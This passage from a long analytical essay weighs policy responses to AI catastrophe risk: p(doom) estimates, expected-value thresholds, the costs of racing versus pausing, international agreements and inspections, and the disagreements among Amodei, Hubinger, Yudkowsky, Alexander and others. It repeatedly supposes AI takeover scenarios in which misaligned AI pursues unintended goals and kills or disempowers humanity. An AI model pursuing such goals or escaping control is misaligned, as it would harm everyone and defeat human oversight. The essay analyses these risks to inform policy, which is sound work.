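| 10% | $3.3 trillion |
| 20% | $6.6 trillion |

The programme is worthwhile at every probability in the table if it costs $10 billion and at none of them if it costs $10 trillion, so in either case officials don't need to decide whose estimate to believe. If it costs $1 trillion, the decision depends on whether they average the estimates arithmetically or geometrically.

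If a measure is worthwhile whenever p(doom) is above 8 percent, the decision is the same whether p(doom) is 12 or 18 percent. A mistake close to the threshold also does little harm, because the measure's benefit there barely exceeds its cost. If the threshold is 2 percent and the right figure is 2.1, a government that rejects the measure loses almost nothing. If the right figure is 20, it loses 180 times as much. Officials should therefore worry more about large errors than about precision.

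The share of the risk that a programme removes is just as uncertain. If the $10 billion programme removed only one part in 10,000, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above about 3 percent. A measure is safe to adopt across the whole range of estimates only if it is worthwhile on cautious values for both the probability and the share removed, and if it doesn't create serious dangers of its own.

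Narayanan and Kapoor's test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, avoids both uncertainties. Better defences against cyberattacks would pass it, since they are useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. But the test in effect treats the risk as zero, so a government that used only this test would reject the $10 billion programme if its only benefit were reducing that risk, even though the programme is worth about four times its cost at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent.

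Officials can get useful estimates of the damage from a carefully described disaster even if people disagree about how likely it is. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Expected-value calculations can lead to strange conclusions when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The lowest final estimate among the 2023 sceptics was one in a million. Eliminating an extinction risk of that size would save, in expectation, about 8,200 of the people now alive. If extinction would also prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, eliminating the risk would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the present population, and would seem to justify almost any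 sacrifice. Even if the risk were one in a trillion, a person could reach the same conclusion by assuming a larger future population.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare acting on tiny probabilities of catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. At such low probabilities, it is uncertain whether an action would help or harm, as well as how much. Banning a technology might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a similar chance of preventing people from developing the medicine that would have stopped a fatal pandemic. Nobody can estimate either chance well enough to know which is larger.

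Most arguments for preventing AI catastrophe don't depend on such odds. The sceptics' median of 0.12 percent is about one in 830, and the benefits to living Americans alone justify the cost of the programmes in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1 percent risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they insist that nobody has a sound basis for that 1 percent. Anyone who suspects that the case for a measure is a wager can repeat the calculation counting only living people. If the measure is then no longer worthwhile, the case for it depends on a guess about how many people will live in the future and a probability too small for anyone to check.

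## What does it cost to be too urgent, or not urgent enough?

Even people who agree that a danger deserves action can misjudge how quickly to act. If they hurry too much, they may adopt a harmful measure, rush to beat a rival who isn't racing them, or use up the public's trust. If they wait too long, the damage may grow beyond anyone's control.

### Racing a rival who isn't racing

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start work on an atomic bomb, because Szilard believed Germany would otherwise build one first. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) points out that Germany decided against such a project in June 1942. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its arms factories needed the materials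 and workers.

The American project grew anyway, with spending reaching 0.4 percent of national output in its peak year, and Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. No other scientist resigned, and officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

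Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake at RAND, a think tank that advised the American military. In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks and turned down a generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to use it. In June 1961 a secret estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, against about forty American ones. Belfield thinks the false alarm may have brought the build-up of such missiles forward by about five years.

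A reader of the essay objected that this is hindsight. Nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a disaster. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin. The clearer mistake was continuing the projects after evidence arrived that there was no race. Another reader noted that people also make the opposite error. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale, not claiming that imaginary races are more common than real ones.

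Checking whether a rival is really racing before starting a sprint can reduce risk more than sprinting immediately. Suppose a national sprint to build advanced AI adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe through haste, but removes 20 points if a reckless rival really is racing. If the chance of a real race is 30 percent, sprinting immediately lowers the risk by only one point on average (0.3 × 20 − 5). Checking first, and sprinting only if the race is real, lowers it by 4.5 points (0.3 × 15), provided the answer comes quickly and is right. Belfield suggests watching a rival's computing power and government spending, and whether its best researchers stop publishing. He also warns that secrecy prolonged both false beliefs, since the government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret.

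### How a pause can backfire

People can also be too hasty in trying to stop AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In several of them, the dangerous work continues underground or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. A national security exemption could shift it to the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Badly written rules may keep companies busy with paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real risks.

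A pause that does stop the work can still cause trouble. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the intermediate models. The world would also spend longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. A resulting recession could make people more hostile to one another, and the system that enforces the pause could become a tool of tyranny. A temporary pause might also never end, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today".

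Campaigning for a pause can backfire even if no pause follows. It may alert governments to AI's strategic importance and so intensify their competition, radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers. If the warnings are ignored and no catastrophe occurs, the people who gave them lose credibility. If a pause comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

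These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom worries least about one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so this pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A worldwide ban with inspections might avoid the exemptions, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

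Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and he accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. Negotiators could limit chip production along with training, for example, or agree in advance on how the pause will end. But these terms take time to work out, so a government acting in a panic is more likely to omit them.

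### When a predicted date moves

As Ord warned, people who attach a date to a danger may lose credibility if the date passes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later, and in November 2025 they had to add a note explaining this.

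AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the past medians of two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
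| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers presented the later dates as a postponement of catastrophe. The Irish Examiner, for example, ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that such articles exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with a different statistic from the new model. It also admitted that it had not made its old medians or new most likely year prominent. Putting a year in the scenario's title also made this misreading likely.

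In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75 percent. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

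Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

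A missed date is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it appears. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a certain year, another gives 10 percent, and the year passes without it. The first person gave a 50 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive by then and the second gave 90 percent, so the result favours the second by less than two to one. A change in the forecast date is also little evidence of how dangerous AI will be when it arrives. Someone whose median forecast becomes three years later expects more time to prepare, but has no new reason to think that people will be able to control the AI.

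The revisions do show that nobody should base a policy on the latest median forecast. An official who relaxed in January 2026 because Kokotajlo's date had moved to the end of 2030 would have had to reverse course by November. The November forecast could also change. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

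### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think warnings of extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect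 the answers.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that they distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. In all groups of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

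This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, not how legislators divide their time or foundations their money. A parliamentary committee can discuss only one subject at a time, so the critics could still be right about institutions.

Extinction warnings may also fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they conclude that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who want quick action on AI may therefore get less of it if they talk only about extinction.

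### When proof comes too late

Waiting for proof is reasonable if harm grows slowly or people can repair it, but it fails when harm grows faster than anyone can respond. Suppose a harm doubles every four days, each increase takes sixteen days to become visible, and a remedy takes eight days to work. By the time the remedy works, the harm has grown for 24 days beyond what officials saw when they decided to act, and is 64 times as large.

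Covid-19 spread through England in this way in early 2020. The first death was on 5 March, and the national lockdown began on 23 March. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model to data on deaths, hospital admissions and blood tests, then changed the date of the lockdown in the model.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
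|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March, the actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, and waiting another week would have caused about 84,000 more. Timing mattered much less once the epidemic was shrinking. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

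Acting early might also have made the response itself less harmful. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced its voluntary restrictions before 16 March. In a second model, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, introducing all the measures a week earlier could have cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Shortening or avoiding lockdown would have mattered a great deal because, as Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports, the inquiry also found that it left "lasting scars", especially on children.

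These results come from models, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions. The comparison with AI is also limited, because by March 2020 people could count cases and deaths from the virus, but nobody has a record of how an AI catastrophe grows. People can, however, measure the growth of AI's abilities. If AI is already speeding up AI research as much as METR estimates, those abilities could advance a long way while governments negotiate a treaty.

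### Comparing the two errors

Whether to risk acting too soon or too late depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the extra loss from waiting when the danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting now is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means when p is greater than F/(F + M).

Suppose a possible danger would cause a loss of 100 units if it is real, and everyone will know in a year whether it is. A measure started now would run for five years and prevent the whole loss, except in the last row of the table, where it would prevent half. People can cancel a reversible measure after a year if the alarm was false, but they must pay for all five years of an irreversible one. The last two columns show how probable the danger must be to justify acting now. In the first, a measure started a year from now would be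 useless. In the second, it would run for four years and prevent 90% as much of the loss.

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Act now if starting in a year is too late | Act now if starting in a year is nearly as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, 2 units a year | 2 | Above 2% | Above 20% |
| Irreversible, 2 units a year | 10 | Above 10% | Above 56% |
| Irreversible, 12 units a year | 60 | Above 60% | Never |
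| Irreversible, 12 units a year, prevents half the loss | 60 | Never | Never |

For the reversible measure, F is 2. If waiting means being too late, M is 90, which is the loss of 100 minus the 10 units that five years of the measure would cost. The threshold is therefore 2/92, or about 2 percent. This asymmetry strongly favours acting early on a cheap, reversible measure, even if the alarm is probably false. For an expensive, irreversible measure, the asymmetry is reversed, because a false alarm then does more harm than waiting. The last column shows that, for the same danger and measures, people should want much stronger evidence before acting if little is lost by waiting a year.

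Extinction would be so large a loss that it pushes the thresholds towards zero, but only for measures whose drawbacks are small by comparison. If enforcing a ban on AI might lead to a permanent world dictatorship or a nuclear war, F is enormous too. A high p(doom) is therefore a much stronger argument for outside inspections than for worldwide surveillance, and anyone proposing such surveillance has to show that its dangers are much less likely than the one it would prevent.

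### When nobody knows what would help

Some people find the risk high but can't tell which measures would reduce it. Karnofsky (2021), in *Call to vigilance*, describes being in this position. He put the chance of world-changing AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060, but saw many open questions about which actions would help and which would harm. He felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance".

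He therefore ended his series of essays on the subject with a call to vigilance instead of the usual call to action. He advises people to do whatever is robustly good now and otherwise to prepare to act later. They might learn about AI and relevant policy, move into a career where they could be useful, or get to know others who work on the problem. He warns against rushing to "do something" and then moving on.

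This is sensible advice for someone who has time and might otherwise support a harmful measure, and following it does little harm if the alarm is false. But it can turn into waiting for proof, because there will always be open questions about what helps. It was easier to follow in 2021, when Karnofsky was almost 90 percent confident of having at least 15 years. A student who begins a ten-year path into government today will be too late if the November forecast for 2027 is right. Anyone who chooses vigilance now should decide in advance what evidence would make them act and which measure they would then support.

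## Why do people with the same estimate recommend different things?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, but he stayed at the company. Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that estimate put p(doom) on front pages.

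Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. Hubinger conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

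Stanciuc thinks the two men differ over whether the argument about competitors is a good enough reason to keep working. Their jobs may also help explain the disagreement. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, while Hubinger works on making models safe. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a better reason to stay in Hubinger's job than in Coxon's, although safety work can also help a company sell its models and keep racing.

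*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. Maxwell also says the 10 percent estimate applies to a future "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the post that Stanciuc quotes. If Hubinger meant to include that condition, his overall estimate could be below 10 percent, because companies and governments might still adopt those safeguards.

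Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has published an estimate of 10 to 25 percent, wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities without halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. He calls a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

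Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban. Häggström wants AI companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk from an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent and favours many partial measures at once. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimated 2.6 percent and still wants the world to do far more.

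| Who | Estimate | Recommendation | What matters most besides the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Worldwide ban | Safety work will not succeed in time |
| Häggström | No figure, but calls catastrophe likely under Amodei's plan | Stop unconditionally | Nobody may help to build something that could end the world |
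| Amodei | 10–25% | Slow down by law, without a general pause | Careful developers can make AI safe, and rivals would not stop |
| MacAskill | 1–40% | Many partial measures at once | Many measures each help a little |
| The reviewer | 2.6% for misaligned AI | Much more alignment research and government action | Safety work has a good chance of success |

These people all chose to argue in public, so their views can't show how closely estimates and recommendations are correlated among researchers in general. Measuring that would require a survey that asks the same people for both. Experts and superforecasters both put AI first on the budget question in the 2022 tournament, but that is only weak evidence.

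### Whether safety work can succeed

The reviewer's 2.6 percent comes from multiplying five steps. There is a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, and a 30 percent chance that better methods fail as well. The reviewer then sees a 40 percent chance that people don't shut the technology down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone:

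0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

This estimate covers only AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The reviewer adds about 8 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI, for a total of about 10 percent. So on the broader definition of p(doom), the estimate of this self-described optimist is close to Hubinger's 10 percent and to the bottom of Amodei's range.

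If more research raised the chance that better methods succeed from 70 to 80 percent, the 2.6 percent risk would fall by about a third, or 0.9 percentage points. The same improvement would lower the risk far more by Yudkowsky and Soares's estimates. For someone who thinks better methods have a 1 percent chance of success and everything else will go wrong, raising that chance to 11 percent would lower the risk by ten points. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore prefer a ban because they believe no available research programme could raise the chance that much in time.

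People can support a ban without being nearly certain of doom, however. The governance team at Soares's institute argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments require strict precautions in nuclear power and other industries against risks hundreds of times less likely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the team proposes a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit somewhat below what several well-known models of 2025 required. Outside monitored facilities, owners could keep no more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

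Amodei's estimate is at least as high as the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues find unacceptable, so a lower estimate can't explain why he rejects a halt. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align superintelligence, while Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small. He says the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, so it was always a mistake to picture it as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

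Hubinger's admission complicates this argument. It may well be possible to build superintelligence safely, as Amodei believes, yet unlikely that anyone will learn how before a company builds it. The decision to continue depends on whether someone will learn in time. Amodei's answer is to slow down, which makes sense if the missing knowledge is a year or two away but much less sense if it is decades away. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that people will think well of the company if they believe the problem is hard but within reach of its methods, and will see little hope there or anywhere else if they believe the problem goes far beyond those methods.

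MacAskill thinks many technical and political measures would each reduce the risk a little, including ways to slow an explosion in AI's abilities. Someone who thinks this does not need to rely entirely on a ban. MacAskill also worries about other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, and does not want measures against an AI takeover to make them worse.

### What a rival would do

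Scher and colleagues agree with Amodei that a country gains little by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that the halt must be worldwide, while Amodei concludes that a halt is infeasible. The two sides disagree about whether the American and Chinese governments could reach an agreement and keep it.

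Aarne and Petrie modelled the second part of that question in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which proposes AI chips with built-in devices for checking how their owners use them. Two powers have agreed to restrict AI, and each must decide whether to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an AI race is worth W. If either cheats, a race follows, which ends in catastrophe with probability p. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If q is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that doesn't end in catastrophe, cheating pays only when

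q > 1 / (W × (1 − p))

When W is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, a power should cheat only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Value of winning | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Never cheat |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | Never cheat |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 36% | 50% |

Doubling the probability of catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent hardly changes the threshold, but raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers it by 18 points. Two governments could both accept the 10 percent estimate and behave differently because one cares much more about dominating the other. Aarne and Petrie consider a value of 1.5 reasonable, though they say it could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that wants as much territory and wealth as it can get. Inspections that reveal cheating quickly keep the cheat's chance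 of winning near 50 percent, which is enough to protect the agreement in the first two rows but not in most of the third.

If the risk of catastrophe, p, is at least 1 − 1/W, where W is the value of winning, cheating isn't justified however likely a government is to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/W, which doesn't follow from their inequality.) The limit is one third when W is 1.5, so in this model persuading both governments that the risk is 35 percent would make their agreement safe from cheating even without inspections. Aarne and Petrie doubt that real governments would behave this way, since a power that was sure to win could give up some of its lead to make the race safer.

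They also admit that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing to other humans is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold falls to 61 percent, which makes the agreement more fragile.

Without an agreement, the probability of catastrophe can be irrelevant to whether a company should race. If a rival is already racing and would be just as likely to cause a catastrophe alone, a company that quits gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. It should then race whether p(doom) is 10 percent or 90 percent. A high estimate is a reason to quit only if quitting lowers the risk. Two Anthropic employees might both put the risk at 20 percent but disagree about what would happen if the company quit. One might expect the risk to fall to 17 percent because the race would slow down, and the other might expect it to rise to 22 percent because a less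 careful company would take the lead.

Amodei is in the second camp. He believes that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to act more responsibly. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. His account is good evidence that companies copy easy practices that attract staff, but it is much less clear whether they would copy demanding ones, such as delaying a model for months.

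### Stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the risk at about one in three but opposes "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, worried companies and countries stop building AI even if their rivals continue, and worried employees resign. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones without a pause, and survival in those futures becomes less likely if people who take alignment seriously leave the leading companies.

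In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of four beliefs: alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, racing is wrong whatever its results, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause. A person could accept or reject the last three at any p(doom). Mowshowitz is unsure how hopeless alignment is in a race, but he expects moderate versions of SURA to do more good than harm even without a pause.

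Coxon's resignation supports the belief about awareness. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and prompted Hubinger's reply. This is strong evidence that a resignation can get attention. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he already favoured regulation, so his response is weak evidence that a resignation can get a law passed.

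Häggström supports SURA on moral grounds. He thinks it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, without waiting for guarantees from competitors. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, and he would let a government agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days in the meantime. Häggström is scathing about this promise. He calculates that if humans lose control after six more generations of Anthropic's models, it would delay the loss of control by 84 days (6 × 14).

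On the same assumption, the legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Both figures are generous, because a company could keep improving AI with its older models while it waits. But Häggström's calculation leaves out a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, which Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Including it would bring the company's total to about 126 days, still far less than a year.

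The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a leading company halt its work on stronger models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Suppose rivals have a 20 percent chance of following, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. If they don't follow, a short pause raises the risk by 1 point because the company loses some of its lead, and stopping for good raises it by 3. The short pause then lowers the risk by 0.8 points on average (0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1), and stopping for good raises it by 0.8 (0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 3). Stopping for good would be better only if it made rivals much more likely to follow.

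Irving points out a practical weakness in his own proposal. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A temporary pause might therefore end too early or continue after it had clearly failed.

Alexander and his critics are closer than their dispute suggests. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. Most of the dispute is about what to do if both fail.

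### What a halt would cost, and whom to trust

People who agree about the danger of AI may still disagree about what we would lose by halting its development. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt lasting decades would leave an enormous number of people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Someone who expects the same cures to arrive slowly, or without superintelligence, has much less reason to object to a halt.

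People also disagree about how long a halt would last. wolajacy fears that a pause might end the development of superintelligence for good, but Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, considers this very unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares the fear to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will probably return to it, and concludes that regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little. Her argument is persuasive about rules that only slow AI down, but it doesn't address the danger that a government might abuse the powers it needs to enforce a halt.

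Scher and colleagues list the risk of authoritarian rule among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement, along with the loss of the American lead in AI, possible leaks of secrets during inspections, and harm to industry and financial markets. They believe the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than their agreement would. Someone who trusts governments less could accept their 10 percent estimate and still oppose giving inspectors that much access.

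In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) extends the same distrust to companies. Alexander's fallback is for careful companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment. Buterin says people who openly want to dominate the world with AI have the same plan, because both groups assume that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. The comparison is unfair to Alexander, who would prefer a pause. But outsiders would have no way to make the winning company use its lead as promised, and a careful company's good intentions may not last through years of competition.

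Amodei's plan avoids part of this problem by putting outside evaluators in the companies and giving a government agency power over the pace, but it depends on Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Someone who expects the law to pass can compare a halt with a wait of 60 to 90 days and regular inspections, while someone who doesn't must compare it with a wait of 14 days and a company's promise.

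### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Others suspect them of wanting strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Axios expected Amodei's June 2026 call for mandatory testing to revive both accusations (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Amodei acknowledges that people have accused his company of hype and of trying to shape regulation to its advantage, but says it has spoken up anyway.

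Coxon wrote that his fears were no "marketing stunt", and his case is the hardest for sceptics to explain, since he attacked both of his former employers and left the industry. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but his warning is also unlikely to have been marketing, because he said publicly, while the company was preparing to sell shares, that it had no plan for its most important safety problem.

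Amodei has more to gain, so his company's sacrifices are better evidence than his statements. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay could reduce Anthropic's lead, and its competitors don't have to match them. But Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the measures to hurt the company much, although share prices move for many reasons.

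Some people who don't lead AI companies also give high estimates. Hinton and many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 see a serious risk, so anyone who ignores Amodei's figure still has theirs to consider.

Self-interest is more likely to distort the other premises. A person who runs an AI company and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent has a strong motive to believe that rivals would do worse and that careful work can make AI safe. Governments could check both beliefs without settling on a p(doom). They could have independent experts estimate how soon competitors would catch up if the company stopped, and ask the company to publish a plan for alignment, which Hubinger says it doesn't yet have.
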